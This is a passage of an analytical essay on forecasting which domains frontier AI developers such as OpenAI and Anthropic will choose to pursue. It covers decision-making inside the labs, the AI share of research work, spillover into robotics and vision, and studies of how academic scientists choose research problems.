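# Predicting which problems frontier AI developers will choose to pursue

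## Who chooses the research problems at an AI company

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. These companies have ideas for far more projects than they can run, so they have to choose which fields and training methods to pursue and which problems to give their staff and computers. Those choices partly determine which abilities AI gains first. Models became good at programming early partly because companies put people, data and money into it. Anyone forecasting AI capabilities therefore has to forecast these choices as well as the technology, and it helps to know who makes them.

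Compute is the computing power, mostly on specialised chips, that a developer uses to train, test and run its models. Training usually starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict what comes next in a very large body of text. Reinforcement learning (RL) typically follows. The model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. An RL environment is a simulated task with automatic grading built in.

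A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for scoring and comparing models. In SWE-bench, one of the examples in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a model receives a real open-source codebase and a real bug report. The model changes the code, and the project's own tests determine whether the bug is fixed. Models went from low single-digit scores to nearly full marks in two years. A developer could turn such a bug into an RL environment by using the test result to train the model.

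### Domain, method and problem

Problem choice is the decision by a researcher, team or company to work on one question or field rather than another. It happens at three levels, with different people in charge at each.

The broadest choice is the domain, such as coding, mathematics or robotics. OpenAI's clearest current example is AI research itself. *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, MIT Technology Review, 2026) reports that by March 2026 the company had made an automated AI researcher its "North Star" for the next few years. OpenAI had combined its work on reasoning models, agents (models that carry out long computer tasks independently) and interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) to pursue that goal. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, imagined a whole research lab inside a data centre. The plan set dates, starting with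 an "intern" by September 2026.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its intern goal, a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It set a target of March 2028 for the full automated researcher. Only a company's top leaders can commit several teams to a goal like this for years while narrowing other lines of work, as OpenAI was doing that year.

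Developers also choose a method for improving their models. A company with spare compute can use it for a larger pretraining run or for more RL, and the balance has shifted towards RL. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the group's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, grew almost twice as fast in the two years after around April 2024 as in the two years before. The acceleration roughly coincided with the first reasoning models and the labs' growing focus on RL. This timing is decent evidence that several developers chose the same method within a short period, but weak evidence that RL caused the speed-up.

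Ideas about method mostly come from staff below the leadership. OpenAI describes a process in which researchers design an improvement, write tests for it, build the infrastructure to try it at scale, catch the bugs, and work it into one of the company's core training runs. Many people can start work on an improvement, but far fewer can approve it for a core run, because these runs are expensive and a bad addition can spoil them.

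The narrowest choice is which single problem or benchmark to work on. In April 2026 Anthropic published a study in which AI agents worked on an open question in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. People picked the question and wrote the scoring rubric, and the agents designed every experiment. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of that gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute, though the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

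Decisions about compute connect the levels of the company. A developer has a roughly fixed stock of chips at any time, which it splits between running products for customers and doing research. Top executives tend to decide this split, because nobody below them is responsible for both this year's revenue and next year's models. Research leaders then divide the research share among projects. Compute is also easy to redirect. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model in August 2026, researchers soon moved most of the freed compute to other models. A domain that a chief executive praises in interviews but gives little compute hardly counts as chosen, though forecasters can see the interviews much more easily than the compute. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists compute allocation as one of three measures that the company proposes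 to share with the public.

Anthropic describes its hierarchy by career stage. A new engineer gets a task that someone else has specified, such as repairing a broken export button. With experience, the engineer gets a goal and works out the approach, for instance to find out why a network slows down under heavy load. The most senior people decide which problems are worth working on and what a team should build next quarter, though other people often do that work.

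AI has made choosing research problems more important, or at least more of a bottleneck. Anthropic's staff, working with highly capable models, now produce far more ideas, tools and initiatives than the company can pursue. However, Anthropic contends that most AI progress comes incrementally from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, so progress could keep compounding even if AI never learns to judge which problems matter. That seems plausible for the overall pace of AI progress, but it helps much less in predicting which domain will improve first. If each senior researcher now steers more work than before, a few people's preferences shape more of the research.

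### How much of the deciding AI does

If AI agents were already setting research agendas, a forecaster would need to study the agents as well as the executives. The best public evidence on whether they are uses a scheme from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides the work of a frontier developer into more than sixty tasks, grouped into six phases. The scheme is modeled on O\*NET, a US database that describes about 1,000 occupations by the tasks people do in them. O\*NET's own entry for computer researchers is too vague to be much use here.

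| Phase | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to allocate resources |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications |
| Build | Code and datasets |
| Run | Training and evaluation runs, hardware, serving models to users |
| Analyse | Experiments, models, deployment, work done elsewhere |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions |

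Problem choice falls mainly in the first phase, and choices of method extend into the second. Epoch AI also scored each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. At 4, AI completes most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises and approves. Epoch AI acknowledges that these scores are the judgement of a few people. It split tasks that call for "taste" especially finely because people disagree about how well AI handles them.

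OpenAI then sorted the output of its researchers' coding agents into these phases, measuring it in tokens, the short chunks of text that a model reads and writes. Every category grew between January and August 2026. Research and infrastructure code dominated in January, and by August technical help and the monitoring of training runs had also grown notably. High-level planning remained a very small share of the output. OpenAI also said that its people still decide the research goals, which ideas and findings deserve more work, and when to scale up, halt or release a system.

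The token count is weaker evidence than it seems that agents have little say in OpenAI's plans, because a decision takes few words. Planning would probably also make up a small fraction of the words that OpenAI's human staff type in a year, and that wouldn't show that the staff have no say. Agents can also influence a decision without writing anything that resembles a plan, by running the experiment whose result settles it. OpenAI's direct statement about who decides is stronger evidence, though the company has an interest in reassuring the public that humans remain in control.

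Academic science offers a rough comparison. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 scientists using ChatGPT. When the scientists were exploring possible directions, they often asked the AI to propose what to investigate. When they were developing a specific research question, they typically brought the question themselves and asked the AI to refine or evaluate it. These findings may not carry over to OpenAI staff, and everyone who conducted the study works for OpenAI or is paid by it. Still, the pattern suggests that AI could shape which problems people choose by proposing the options, even if people make every formal decision.

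OpenAI published a follow-up on November 18, 2026, reporting that its agents completed a larger share of delegated tasks without help. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, their success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13% to 35% (The Rundown AI, *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks*, 2026). The mix of tasks changed over those months, so some of the gain may come from researchers learning what to delegate. Results also varied widely by type of task. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models (Udinmwen, *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half...*, 2026).

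The staff OpenAI interviewed for the follow-up still criticised the agents' research judgement. They said people had come up with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that the interviewers sampled, but that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights about pretraining for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that the human edge in ideas would last. If the staff are right, AI is starting to influence which methods researchers pursue, by suggesting ideas that people then accept or reject, well before it has any say over which domains they work in.

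The Rundown AI reports that, by Anthropic's own index, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Claude "leads" work when it completes most of a task from a person's broad prompt, under human supervision, which is close to a 4 on Epoch AI's scale. The index measures how much of the work AI carries out, so it could rise a long way while people still chose every problem.

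Another Anthropic test comes closer to measuring choice. Anthropic collected 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher took a wrong turn, showed Claude only the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the person had the better suggestion. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the time, and the best model of April 2026 won 64%. The test favors the models because Anthropic picked moments where the human went wrong. On 127 other moments where the human's move was already strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. Choosing the next step in a session is also a very small decision. For forecasts a year or so ahead, people's choices of domain are still the ones worth modelling.

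### Feasible and pursued

The best-known forecasts of AI abilities deliberately leave out which problems labs will choose to pursue. In the large surveys of AI researchers that began in 2016, respondents estimated when various tasks would become feasible. The survey designers defined a task as feasible when one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year if it chose to, and told respondents to ignore whether the lab would choose to.

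AI Impacts' *Concrete AI tasks for forecasting* (2016) lists the tasks in the first survey, and companies would have much more reason to pursue some than others. Developers were bound to pursue tasks such as writing simple Python programs or answering factual questions from the internet better than an expert. Other tasks seem unlikely to be part of any company's business plan, such as beating the best human players on new levels of Angry Birds, assembling any LEGO set with non-specialised robot hardware, or defeating the best Go players after training on only as many games as those players have played. AI Impacts estimated that AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol, had played about a hundred million games against itself, while Lee had played roughly 50,000 in his life.

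A good lab might have been able to do the Go task years ago, but that would have meant putting a strong team on it for months with no customer waiting for the result. If a respondent had predicted that the task would be feasible by 2022, and a lab had done it in 2021, the forecast would have been right. But if no well-resourced lab ever tried, the lack of a result tells us almost nothing, and no later event will show whether the forecast was right.

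It was sensible for the survey to ask only about feasibility. Machine learning researchers know a lot about what techniques can do but have no special insight into corporate strategy, so a question that mixed the two would get less clear answers. However, readers tend to treat the surveyed dates as dates of arrival, and a feasible task usually gets done only if some developer tries to do it. Occasionally a task gets done anyway because work on something else improved the model in a field that nobody had targeted, which is called spillover. Developers can also pursue a task before anyone knows whether it is feasible. OpenAI is pursuing an automated researcher, and whether one is feasible by March 2028 remains an open question.

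A forecast about what developers will pursue needs a question as definite as the surveys' tasks. A usable question names the developer, the domain, what would count as a push, and a date. A push is a sustained commitment of people, data and compute to one domain, large enough to be visible from outside the company. One usable question is whether Anthropic will release, by December 31, 2027, a model or product that it built specifically to control robots. "Will AI companies get serious about robotics?" is too vague, because some of them already are and "serious" has no clear definition.

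The question names Anthropic because rivals can choose differently in the same year. "Built specifically" excludes a general-purpose model that happens to have become decent at controlling robots. Requiring a release makes the answer checkable, but it also means that a secret robotics team of two hundred people would count as a no until it released something. A forecaster who suspects that such a team exists has to estimate separately whether it will have released anything by the end of 2027.

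## How much the choice of problem affects a capability forecast

Whether Anthropic will release a robot-control model by the end of 2027 is a question about one company's plans. Most forecasters care more about the ability itself, such as whether any AI will be able to load a dishwasher with a humanoid robot by then. That could happen because a developer pushed for it and succeeded, or by spillover with nobody pushing. Adding the two routes gives

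P(capability) = q·s + (1 − q)·r

where q is the chance that some frontier developer pursues the domain in time, s is the chance of success if one does, and r is the chance that the ability turns up anyway if none does.

With hypothetical values of q = 0.4 and s = 0.6, the forecast is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.54 if r is 0.5. If r is 0.05, the forecast is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.27. The forecast halves even though the forecaster's view of what companies will do stays the same.

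The formula rearranges to r + q·(s − r), so a change in q moves the forecast by s − r times that change. Suppose s is 0.6 and a robotics hiring spree leads the forecaster to raise q from 0.4 to 0.8. If r is 0.5, s − r is 0.1 and the forecast rises from 0.54 to 0.58. If r is 0.05, s − r is 0.55 and the forecast rises from 0.27 to 0.49. It therefore makes sense to estimate r roughly before working hard on q.

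In the formula, s is the chance of success when a company thought the domain worth trying, because developers tend to pick domains where they expect to succeed. If a government paid a reluctant company to try, the chance would probably be lower. The value of r depends on what developers work on instead. For example, a big effort on computer vision is more likely to lead to a dishwasher-loading robot than a big effort on algebra is.

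### Deep and contingent worlds

The usual size of r depends on how AI abilities are related. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, written just after Google released Gemini 3, Greg Burnham describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks, so all a developer can do is raise that ability, which improves everything. In the "contingent" world, there are many separate abilities, and a developer has to improve each one through separate work.

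In a fully deep world, an ability is as likely to appear without a push as with one (r = s), so the chance of a push, q, doesn't affect the forecast. In a fully contingent world, the ability never appears without a push (r = 0), so the forecast is q times s, and halving the chance of a push halves the chance of the ability. AI history has examples of both. AlphaGo fits the contingent case, since it was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else. Early language models fit the deep case, since they were trained only to predict the next word of fairly uncurated web text and beat specialised systems at one language task after another.

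It is hard to tell from benchmark scores whether general progress improves many abilities at once or each ability needs separate work. Customers want models that are good at many things, so if each ability did need separate work, developers would do that work and the scores would still rise together.

Burnham looked for a difference with principal component analysis, which builds weighted sums of the benchmark scores and measures how much of the variation between models a few of them explain. He used the scores behind Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, keeping only benchmarks from 2023 onwards and models with at least eight scores, and took each model's best result across reasoning settings. Many scores were missing, so he filled each gap with a weighted average from the five nearest neighbours in the data.

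One weighted sum of benchmark scores explained about half of the variance. Its main weights were all positive and similar in size, from 0.19 to 0.30, so it's close to a plain average, and Burnham calls it general capability. He compared the remaining components with what random data of the same shape would produce, and nearly all of them looked like noise. One borderline exception had high weights on benchmarks of computer use and office work, and negative weights on two tests of visual understanding and the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. The five models that scored highest on this component were all Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

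Burnham read this as a sign that Anthropic had made Claude this way on purpose. The company concentrated on agentic coding, and without extra investment its models didn't become exceptional at advanced mathematics. He counted that as a bit of evidence for the contingent world. The evidence is weak because the component barely stood out from noise, and the five Claude models probably share much of their training, so they are closer to one data point than to five. However, filling in missing scores from neighbouring ones probably hides some real unevenness between models, which would make general capability look more dominant than it is.

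Epoch AI has also measured how similarly benchmarks rank models. The median rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks was 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

Release dates explain much of this result, so it is weaker evidence for the deep world than it looks. Newer models generally have more training compute and beat older ones on nearly everything. One benchmark in the set, METR's Time Horizons, covers models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and models that far apart will rank the same way on almost any test. Some pairs of benchmarks also had as few as five models in common. The 0.73 figure doesn't show whether, among models released within a few months of each other, the one that is better at a targeted skill is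 also better at skills nobody targeted, and a forecaster would want to know that to estimate r.

Burnham thought the developers' spending was better evidence. They invest heavily in specialised data, including RL environments for particular industries, which suggests they don't expect general progress alone to produce those skills. But a company might buy such environments even if training on them generalised very well, so this evidence isn't conclusive either.

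### Robots

Robotics is a useful test of spillover because developers have built general-purpose models mainly for language, code and images. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, July 2026) reports Anthropic's tests of several such models, which improved steadily but unevenly from one generation to the next without any robotics training. On a good run, a model could write its own tools to walk a four-legged robot slowly through a maze. The results depended heavily on how the researchers connected the model to the robot. Models that moved a simulated arm directly had success rates of 0 to 5.5% on full kitchen tasks. Models did far better when they supervised a separate neural network already trained to move the arm, though the pair still did worse than that network alone. No model ever got a collapsed humanoid robot to stand up.

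Progress after that was fast. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, and Williams (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* that it briefly topped RoboDojo, a robot-control benchmark, ahead of models built specially for robots. It still had to stop for seconds at a time to think about its next movement.

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (late November 2026) gives the most detailed results. The firm gave each language model control of a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid on ten household and light industrial tasks. Each model had five practice episodes per task and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then faced ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41.

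The 61% average hides large differences between tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra was perfect at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a moving cart. But across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and no model ever got all the laundry into the washing machine. A forecaster who used the average to estimate spillover to loading a dishwasher would be far too optimistic.

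It's also not clear that the latest gains are spillover. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) has the best evidence on this, though Playground's business is evaluating robot-control models, which gives it some interest in the field looking exciting. Language models control robots by writing code, so their robot skill should follow their coding skill. Across 21 language models it mostly did, with a rank correlation of 0.81 between coding scores and Playground's robot rating.

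The newest leading models then scored well above that trend. Playground fitted a line to the models released before October and measured how far above it later models scored. GPT-6.2 Astra was 382 points higher than its coding scores predicted, and Claude Fable 5.2 was 190 points higher. On Playground's scale, a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of outscoring a rival, so these gaps correspond to roughly nine and three times the predicted odds. Adjusting for general intelligence scores hardly changed the gaps.

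Playground suspects that the labs fine-tuned these models on robot tasks, but acknowledges that this can't be determined from public results. If that's right, spillover gave language models a fair amount of robotics ability, and a deliberate effort then sped up their progress.

OpenAI has acted on its view of spillover. In *OpenAI disbands its robotics team*, Shao (2026) reported in November that the company had moved its robotics researchers into its main research team. OpenAI said that at the start of the year it had expected to build its robotics work on models like Sora, its video generator, but changed its mind when GPT-6 Astra and other general models turned out to be directly usable for robots. In effect, OpenAI raised its estimate of r in the formula and concluded that it no longer needed a separate team. Cost may also have played a part, since OpenAI was under pressure to reduce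 heavy losses and had already cut other side projects.

The reorganisation makes r harder for outsiders to estimate. People who know robotics now work alongside the people who train the general models. If they add some robot data to a core training run, the resulting skill will look like spillover to outsiders.

### Vision

Models are still weak at vision, and a model that misjudges where a dish is can't put it in a rack. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that are easy for people, grouped into families of four close variants. Its strictest measure counts a family as solved only if the model answers all four variants correctly on all four tries at each.

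Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across 18 models. Extra reasoning, which has driven much progress in mathematics, barely helped with vision. Cutting the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low reduced its score by 42.4 percentage points on mathematical and algorithmic questions, but by only 3.1 points on vision. We would expect this pattern if progress depended on which problems developers chose to pursue.

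The results also differ by developer. GPT-6.2 Astra reliably solved 90.2% of the vision families, compared with 62.4% for Claude Fable 5.2. The gap between the two models was about half as wide on mathematical and algorithmic questions. Burnham found the same weakness in vision in earlier Claude models.

The way Kelly and colleagues chose their questions is a reason for caution here. They kept a question only if at least one model on a test panel got it wrong, and the panel began with two Google models, two Anthropic models and one from OpenAI. The exam therefore over-represents questions that earlier models got wrong, probably especially those that Google's and Anthropic's models got wrong.

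Other benchmarks have found similar results. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) traced 53% of 8,573 failed answers to perception and only 5% to abstract reasoning. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra ranked first on more of the 21 perceptual skills than any other model, but it trailed Alibaba's Qwen-3.8-Max at judging colour.

The vision scores also suggest another explanation for the robot results. The table compares four recent models with their predecessors.

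| Newer model (predecessor) | Vision families solved reliably, old and new (Kelly and colleagues) | Robot rating compared with coding trend (Playground) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (GPT-6 Astra) | 73.9%, 90.2% | 382 points above |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (GPT-6.1 Sol) | 67.9%, 81.7% | 237 points above, from a single robot benchmark |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Claude Fable 5.1) | 30.5%, 62.4% | 190 points above |
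| Gemini 4 Carbon (Gemini 4 Argon) | 66.7%, 69.9% | close to the trend |

Three models did better on robot tasks than the coding trend predicts, and they are the three whose vision improved a lot. Gemini 4 Carbon got much better at coding but hardly any better at vision, and it stayed on the trend. Four models are too few to prove anything, and the gains in both vision and robotics could come from the same undisclosed robot training. But it's quite possible that developers worked on vision for ordinary reasons, such as reading screens, and that the models gained some robot skill as a side effect. In that case, a robotics forecast should depend partly on a forecast of which developers are working to improve vision.

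### Whether reinforcement learning carries over

Developers now improve their models largely through RL, so r also depends on whether practice in one domain helps in others. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports an experiment on this with a language world model, which predicts how a computer environment will respond to an agent's action. The researchers ran RL using only data from a terminal, where users type commands, and also tested the model on three other text-based domains. Within 100 training steps, its score rose by 14.2 points on the terminal, 11.5 on software engineering, 11.8 on web search and 5.0 on tool use.

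For software engineering and search, spillover was about four fifths as large as the targeted gain. That is high, but all four domains involve text going into a computer and text coming out. The model had also never had world-model training, and the gains began within ten steps, so some of the improvement may just come from learning what kind of answer the task requires.

*From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a survey of RL environments, attributes the strong transfer from RL on mathematics, code and science to the large amount of such material in pretraining text. On this account, RL mostly draws out knowledge that a model already has. RL on abstract logic, which is rarer in pretraining text, brings minimal benefit in other domains. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison in which RL preserved more generalisation than training on worked examples, though preserving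 old abilities is a weaker result than adding new ones.

Burnham also suggested testing whether general capability predicts scores on a benchmark of something unusual that developers hadn't trained for. ARC-AGI-3 comes fairly close. It puts a model in unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so the model has to work out the goal and the rules. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. This is probably the strongest evidence for the deep view. However, the ARC-AGI series is famous, and a developer could practise on similar games, so nobody outside OpenAI can be sure how unfamiliar these were to Astra.

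r seems to be high for work with text and software and much lower for work that depends on fine perception or physical contact. Someone forecasting whether AI will master a new programming language can nearly ignore what developers plan to do, but those plans matter a great deal when forecasting whether AI will learn to do laundry.

### Extrapolating from what AI can do now

Many forecasters extend the trend in what AI can already do without asking which problems developers will choose to pursue. Ege Erdil (2025) argued in *What AI can currently do is not the story* that this works for tasks AI already does with minimal competence but fails badly for tasks it can't do yet. His best evidence is a table of what AI could and couldn't do that the AI researcher Andrew Ng published in 2016. The table omits question answering, reading comprehension, image generation, programming and mathematics,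 which were among the most discussed AI abilities by 2025.

Erdil thinks economists have made the same mistake. Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would add about 0.7% to economic output over ten years. He started with the roughly 20% of tasks exposed to language models, assumed that about 23% of those would be worth automating, and applied a cost saving of around 15%. Erdil thought this was a fair estimate for slightly better language models but a poor one for the AI that would exist in 2034.

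He proposed reasoning from the human brain instead. The brain performs roughly 10^15 operations per second, and a 30-year-old has lived for about a billion seconds, so 10^24 operations should be enough to train a network on any cognitive task people can do. AI developers passed that amount around 2023. They also have enough data for most tasks, but they lack an algorithm as good as the brain's.

Evolution found that algorithm with at most about 10^45 operations of search. Erdil estimated that humans had done between 10^26 and 10^30 so far, and assumed that the total needed was equally likely to fall at any order of magnitude from there to 10^45. He expected cumulative search to grow a thousandfold by 2030, which would cover three of the remaining 15 to 19 orders of magnitude and give a chance of up to about 20% of finding the algorithm by then. He halved this because the model might be wrong,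 then said the true figure should be significantly higher than 10%, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more compute.

The argument also implies that AI should first match people where data is plentiful and evolution had little time to give humans an efficient algorithm. AI should therefore match people at scientific reasoning before perception and movement, which evolution refined for hundreds of millions of years. This has held up well so far, since models that excel at mathematics still miscount objects in a picture.

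But Erdil's method estimates how difficult a task is, which mostly affects s, and leaves out q. He says that developers have enough data for most tasks, but somebody has to choose to collect it, and that costs a lot of money for handling wet dishes or crumpled clothes. The 2016 table has a similar gap, since difficulty alone would not have shown that companies would push on programming.

Extrapolating a trend from low scores has the same problem. If no language model finished the laundry in November 2026 because no developer had seriously trained one to do it, a single company could change the result within a year or so, and the old scores would not have predicted the change.

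## What studies of scientists show about problem choice

Predicting whether any company will seriously train a model to do laundry requires estimating q, the chance that a developer pursues a domain in time. Such an estimate usually starts with a base rate, meaning how often similar choices went each way in the past. There is no good public record of the problems that frontier developers considered and turned down. But researchers have studied how academic scientists choose problems for decades, with millions of published papers to draw on.

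Much of this research goes back to the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who wrote in 1959 about an "essential tension" between tradition and innovation. Kuhn thought that successful scientists had to be both traditionalists and rebels. A scientist who adds to an established line of work can publish steadily and build a career, but probably won't find anything very surprising. New directions fail more often, and a scientist who pursues one can look idle for years, as Andrew Wiles did while proving Fermat's Last Theorem.

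The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu argued in 1975 that scientists compete for standing among peers who are also their rivals, and put their effort where they expect it to bring the most recognition. Newcomers can play safe by doing more of what established scientists already respect, which Bourdieu called succession, or they can try to change what the field counts as good work, which he called subversion. Subversion fails more often but can put a newcomer at the top of the field. On this view, a problem's appeal depends on who else cares about it as well as on how interesting it is. Later theorists built formal models of this competition for credit.

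### Repeats, new links and jumps

In *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2013) measured how often scientists take the risky option. They used 6,455,756 abstracts of biomedical articles from 1934 to 2008 that the US National Library of Medicine had labelled with at least two chemicals. From these they built a network of chemicals, linking any two that appear in the same article. By 2008 the network had 181,078 chemicals and almost 85 million links.

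A repeat covers a pair of chemicals that earlier articles had already linked. A new link joins two known chemicals for the first time. A jump brings in a chemical that wasn't in the network, such as a newly designed drug.

Repeats made up 85.8% of the links that scientists published between 1983 and 2008, new links 12.4% and jumps 1.8%. These shares barely changed over the period, although the number of possible new links for every known one rose from 22 to 188. If scientists had been choosing according to what was left to discover, we would expect the share of new links to have risen, even though most of the possible links were surely not worth pursuing. Foster and colleagues also found that when scientists made new links, they increasingly preferred to join closely related chemicals, after allowing for how many links of each kind were available.

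Riskier articles earned more citations over the three years after publication. The table classifies links in its second column and whole articles in the other two. An article with at least one new chemical counts as a "jump", and an article with a new link but no new chemical counts as "new".

| Strategy | Share of published links, 1983–2008 | Mean citations, 1983–2002 | Success rate needed to match a repeat |
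|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat | 85.8% | 8.38 | – |
| New link | 12.4% | 11.00 | 0.76 times the repeat's rate |
| Jump | 1.8% | 12.90 | 0.65 times the repeat's rate |

Whether the extra citations justify the risk depends on how often risky projects fail, which published articles can't show. Foster and colleagues therefore worked out how often risky projects would have to succeed. They assumed a scientist who cares only about the average number of citations, so that the value of a project is its chance of publication times the citations it would earn. A jump is worth as much as a repeat when

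p(jump) × 12.90 = p(repeat) × 8.38

which gives p(jump) = 0.65 × p(repeat). If 80% of repeat projects end in a publication, at least 52% of jumps would have to. Foster and colleagues thought it unlikely that jumps do that well, and concluded that repeating is probably the best strategy for a scientist who wants citations. This is a judgement about failure rates that nobody measured, but it seems right, especially since a jump probably also takes longer.

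Foster and colleagues suggest that scientists occasionally jump as a gamble for a chance at fame. They looked at the winners of 137 prizes in biomedicine and chemistry, 7,594 people who wrote 241,176 articles. In the thirty years before their prizes, the winners made more jumps than the average scientist, and also more new links between closely related chemicals. The differences were small in absolute terms but large relative to how rare these strategies are. However, prize committees look for novelty, so we would expect winners to have more novel papers even if they gambled no more than anyone else and were just luckier.

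The biggest limitation is that the 85.8% is the share of repeats among published links, which leaves out failed projects. Risky work presumably makes up a larger share of what scientists attempt than of what they publish. For example, suppose that 80% of repeats but only 40% of riskier projects end in a publication. If each link is treated as a project, the 14.2% of published links that were new or jumps would come from about 25% of attempts, so scientists would still be cautious, but much less so than their publications suggest.

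These figures come from the 2013 preprint. The journal version appeared in the *American Sociological Review* in 2015. UChicago Medicine's *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds* (2015) reports the same ratio of about six repeats to every riskier finding, and the same conclusion that the rewards don't make up for the risk.

Caution also seems to make science slower. In *Choosing experiments to accelerate collective discovery*, Rzhetsky, Foster and colleagues (2015) modelled science as a series of experiments that gradually uncover a network of molecules, and compared biomedical scientists' choices with more efficient ways of searching. The scientists stayed close to central, well-known molecules. According to UChicago Medicine, they became more conservative as a field aged, while the best of thousands of simulated strategies became riskier over time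 and searched for more distant connections. The loss of efficiency was greatest in mature fields.

So an old field may contain fairly easy discoveries that its own scientists have had little reason to look for. An AI developer doesn't share those scientists' career worries, and its chance of success in a neglected part of the field could be higher than the field's slow progress suggests. But the model is about finding links, and many of the links that scientists ignore may be of no use to a company.

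### How far scientists move

Scientists also tend to stay near what they already know. Jia, Wang and Szymanski (2017), in *Quantifying patterns of research interest evolution*, studied 14,715 physicists who had each published at least 16 papers in the journals of the American Physical Society between 1976 and 2009. The journals label papers with subject codes, which fall into 67 main topics. For each physicist, Jia and colleagues compared the mix of topics in the first eight papers with the mix in the last eight, using

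J = 1 − (g₁ · g₂) / (‖g₁‖ ‖g₂‖)

where g₁ and g₂ list the weight of each topic in the early and late papers. J is 0 if the two mixes are identical and 1 if they have no topic in common.

The number of physicists fell exponentially as J rose. Most had changed little, and very few had ended up somewhere completely different.

Jia and colleagues then altered the publication records to see what produced this pattern. When they replaced each physicist's subjects with random ones, most physicists appeared to have changed subjects a great deal, so they must actually move mostly to related subjects. When they kept only the first paper on each subject, moderate change became the most common result, which suggests that physicists change little largely because they return to a few core subjects. Shuffling the order of the papers made big changes much rarer. In the real records, physicists tended to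 continue with recent subjects and leave old ones behind, so their small changes added up over a career.

The data probably understate big moves, because a physicist who left for biology or AI would have stopped publishing in these journals, often before reaching 16 papers. The period also matters, since *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* (2018) reports that scientists have switched topics more often over the last century. Other research also suggests that change is gradual, though. *Balancing Specialization and Adaptation in a Transforming Scientific Landscape* (2023) cites evidence that most physicists reach entirely different topics by the end of their careers, but often within the same general area. The sociologist Thomas Gieryn had described one way this happens, which he called accretion, where scientists working on several problems add a new one without giving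 up the rest.

*The speed of information propagation in the scientific network distorts biomedical research* (2022) found that biomedical scientists combine only a small percentage of the facts available to them, and that they combine facts faster when those facts started out close together in the citation network. Early discoveries in a field therefore partly determine which later ones scientists make.

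Hill and colleagues found that the further researchers move from their past work, the less impact their new work usually has, a pattern they call the "pivot penalty." In *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an evaluator praised the study's data and broad scope but objected that it said too little about the benefits of pivoting. The evaluator also argued that the timing of rewards or changes in what journals want might explain some of the penalty, and questioned the use of journals instead of fields in the analysis.

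*The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) reports that applicants to PhD programmes were less likely to get in if they changed discipline. Applicants have had little time to build up expertise, contacts and reputation, so losing these may not fully explain the penalty that established scientists face. A recommendation letter from someone who publishes in the new discipline seemed to remove about three quarters of the admissions penalty, though the evidence for this is only suggestive. Applicants who changed discipline and did get in were less likely to graduate, and no more likely to do exceptional work later, so the admissions committees' doubts had some basis.

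### Career stage and prestige

If career pressure makes scientists cautious, they should take more risks after getting tenure, which is close to a job for life. In *Tenure and Research Trajectories*, Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tested this by following 12,611 US academics in 15 disciplines from five years before tenure to five years after. After tenure, their papers were more likely to combine earlier research in unusual ways, but less likely to be among the 5% most cited in their subfield that year.

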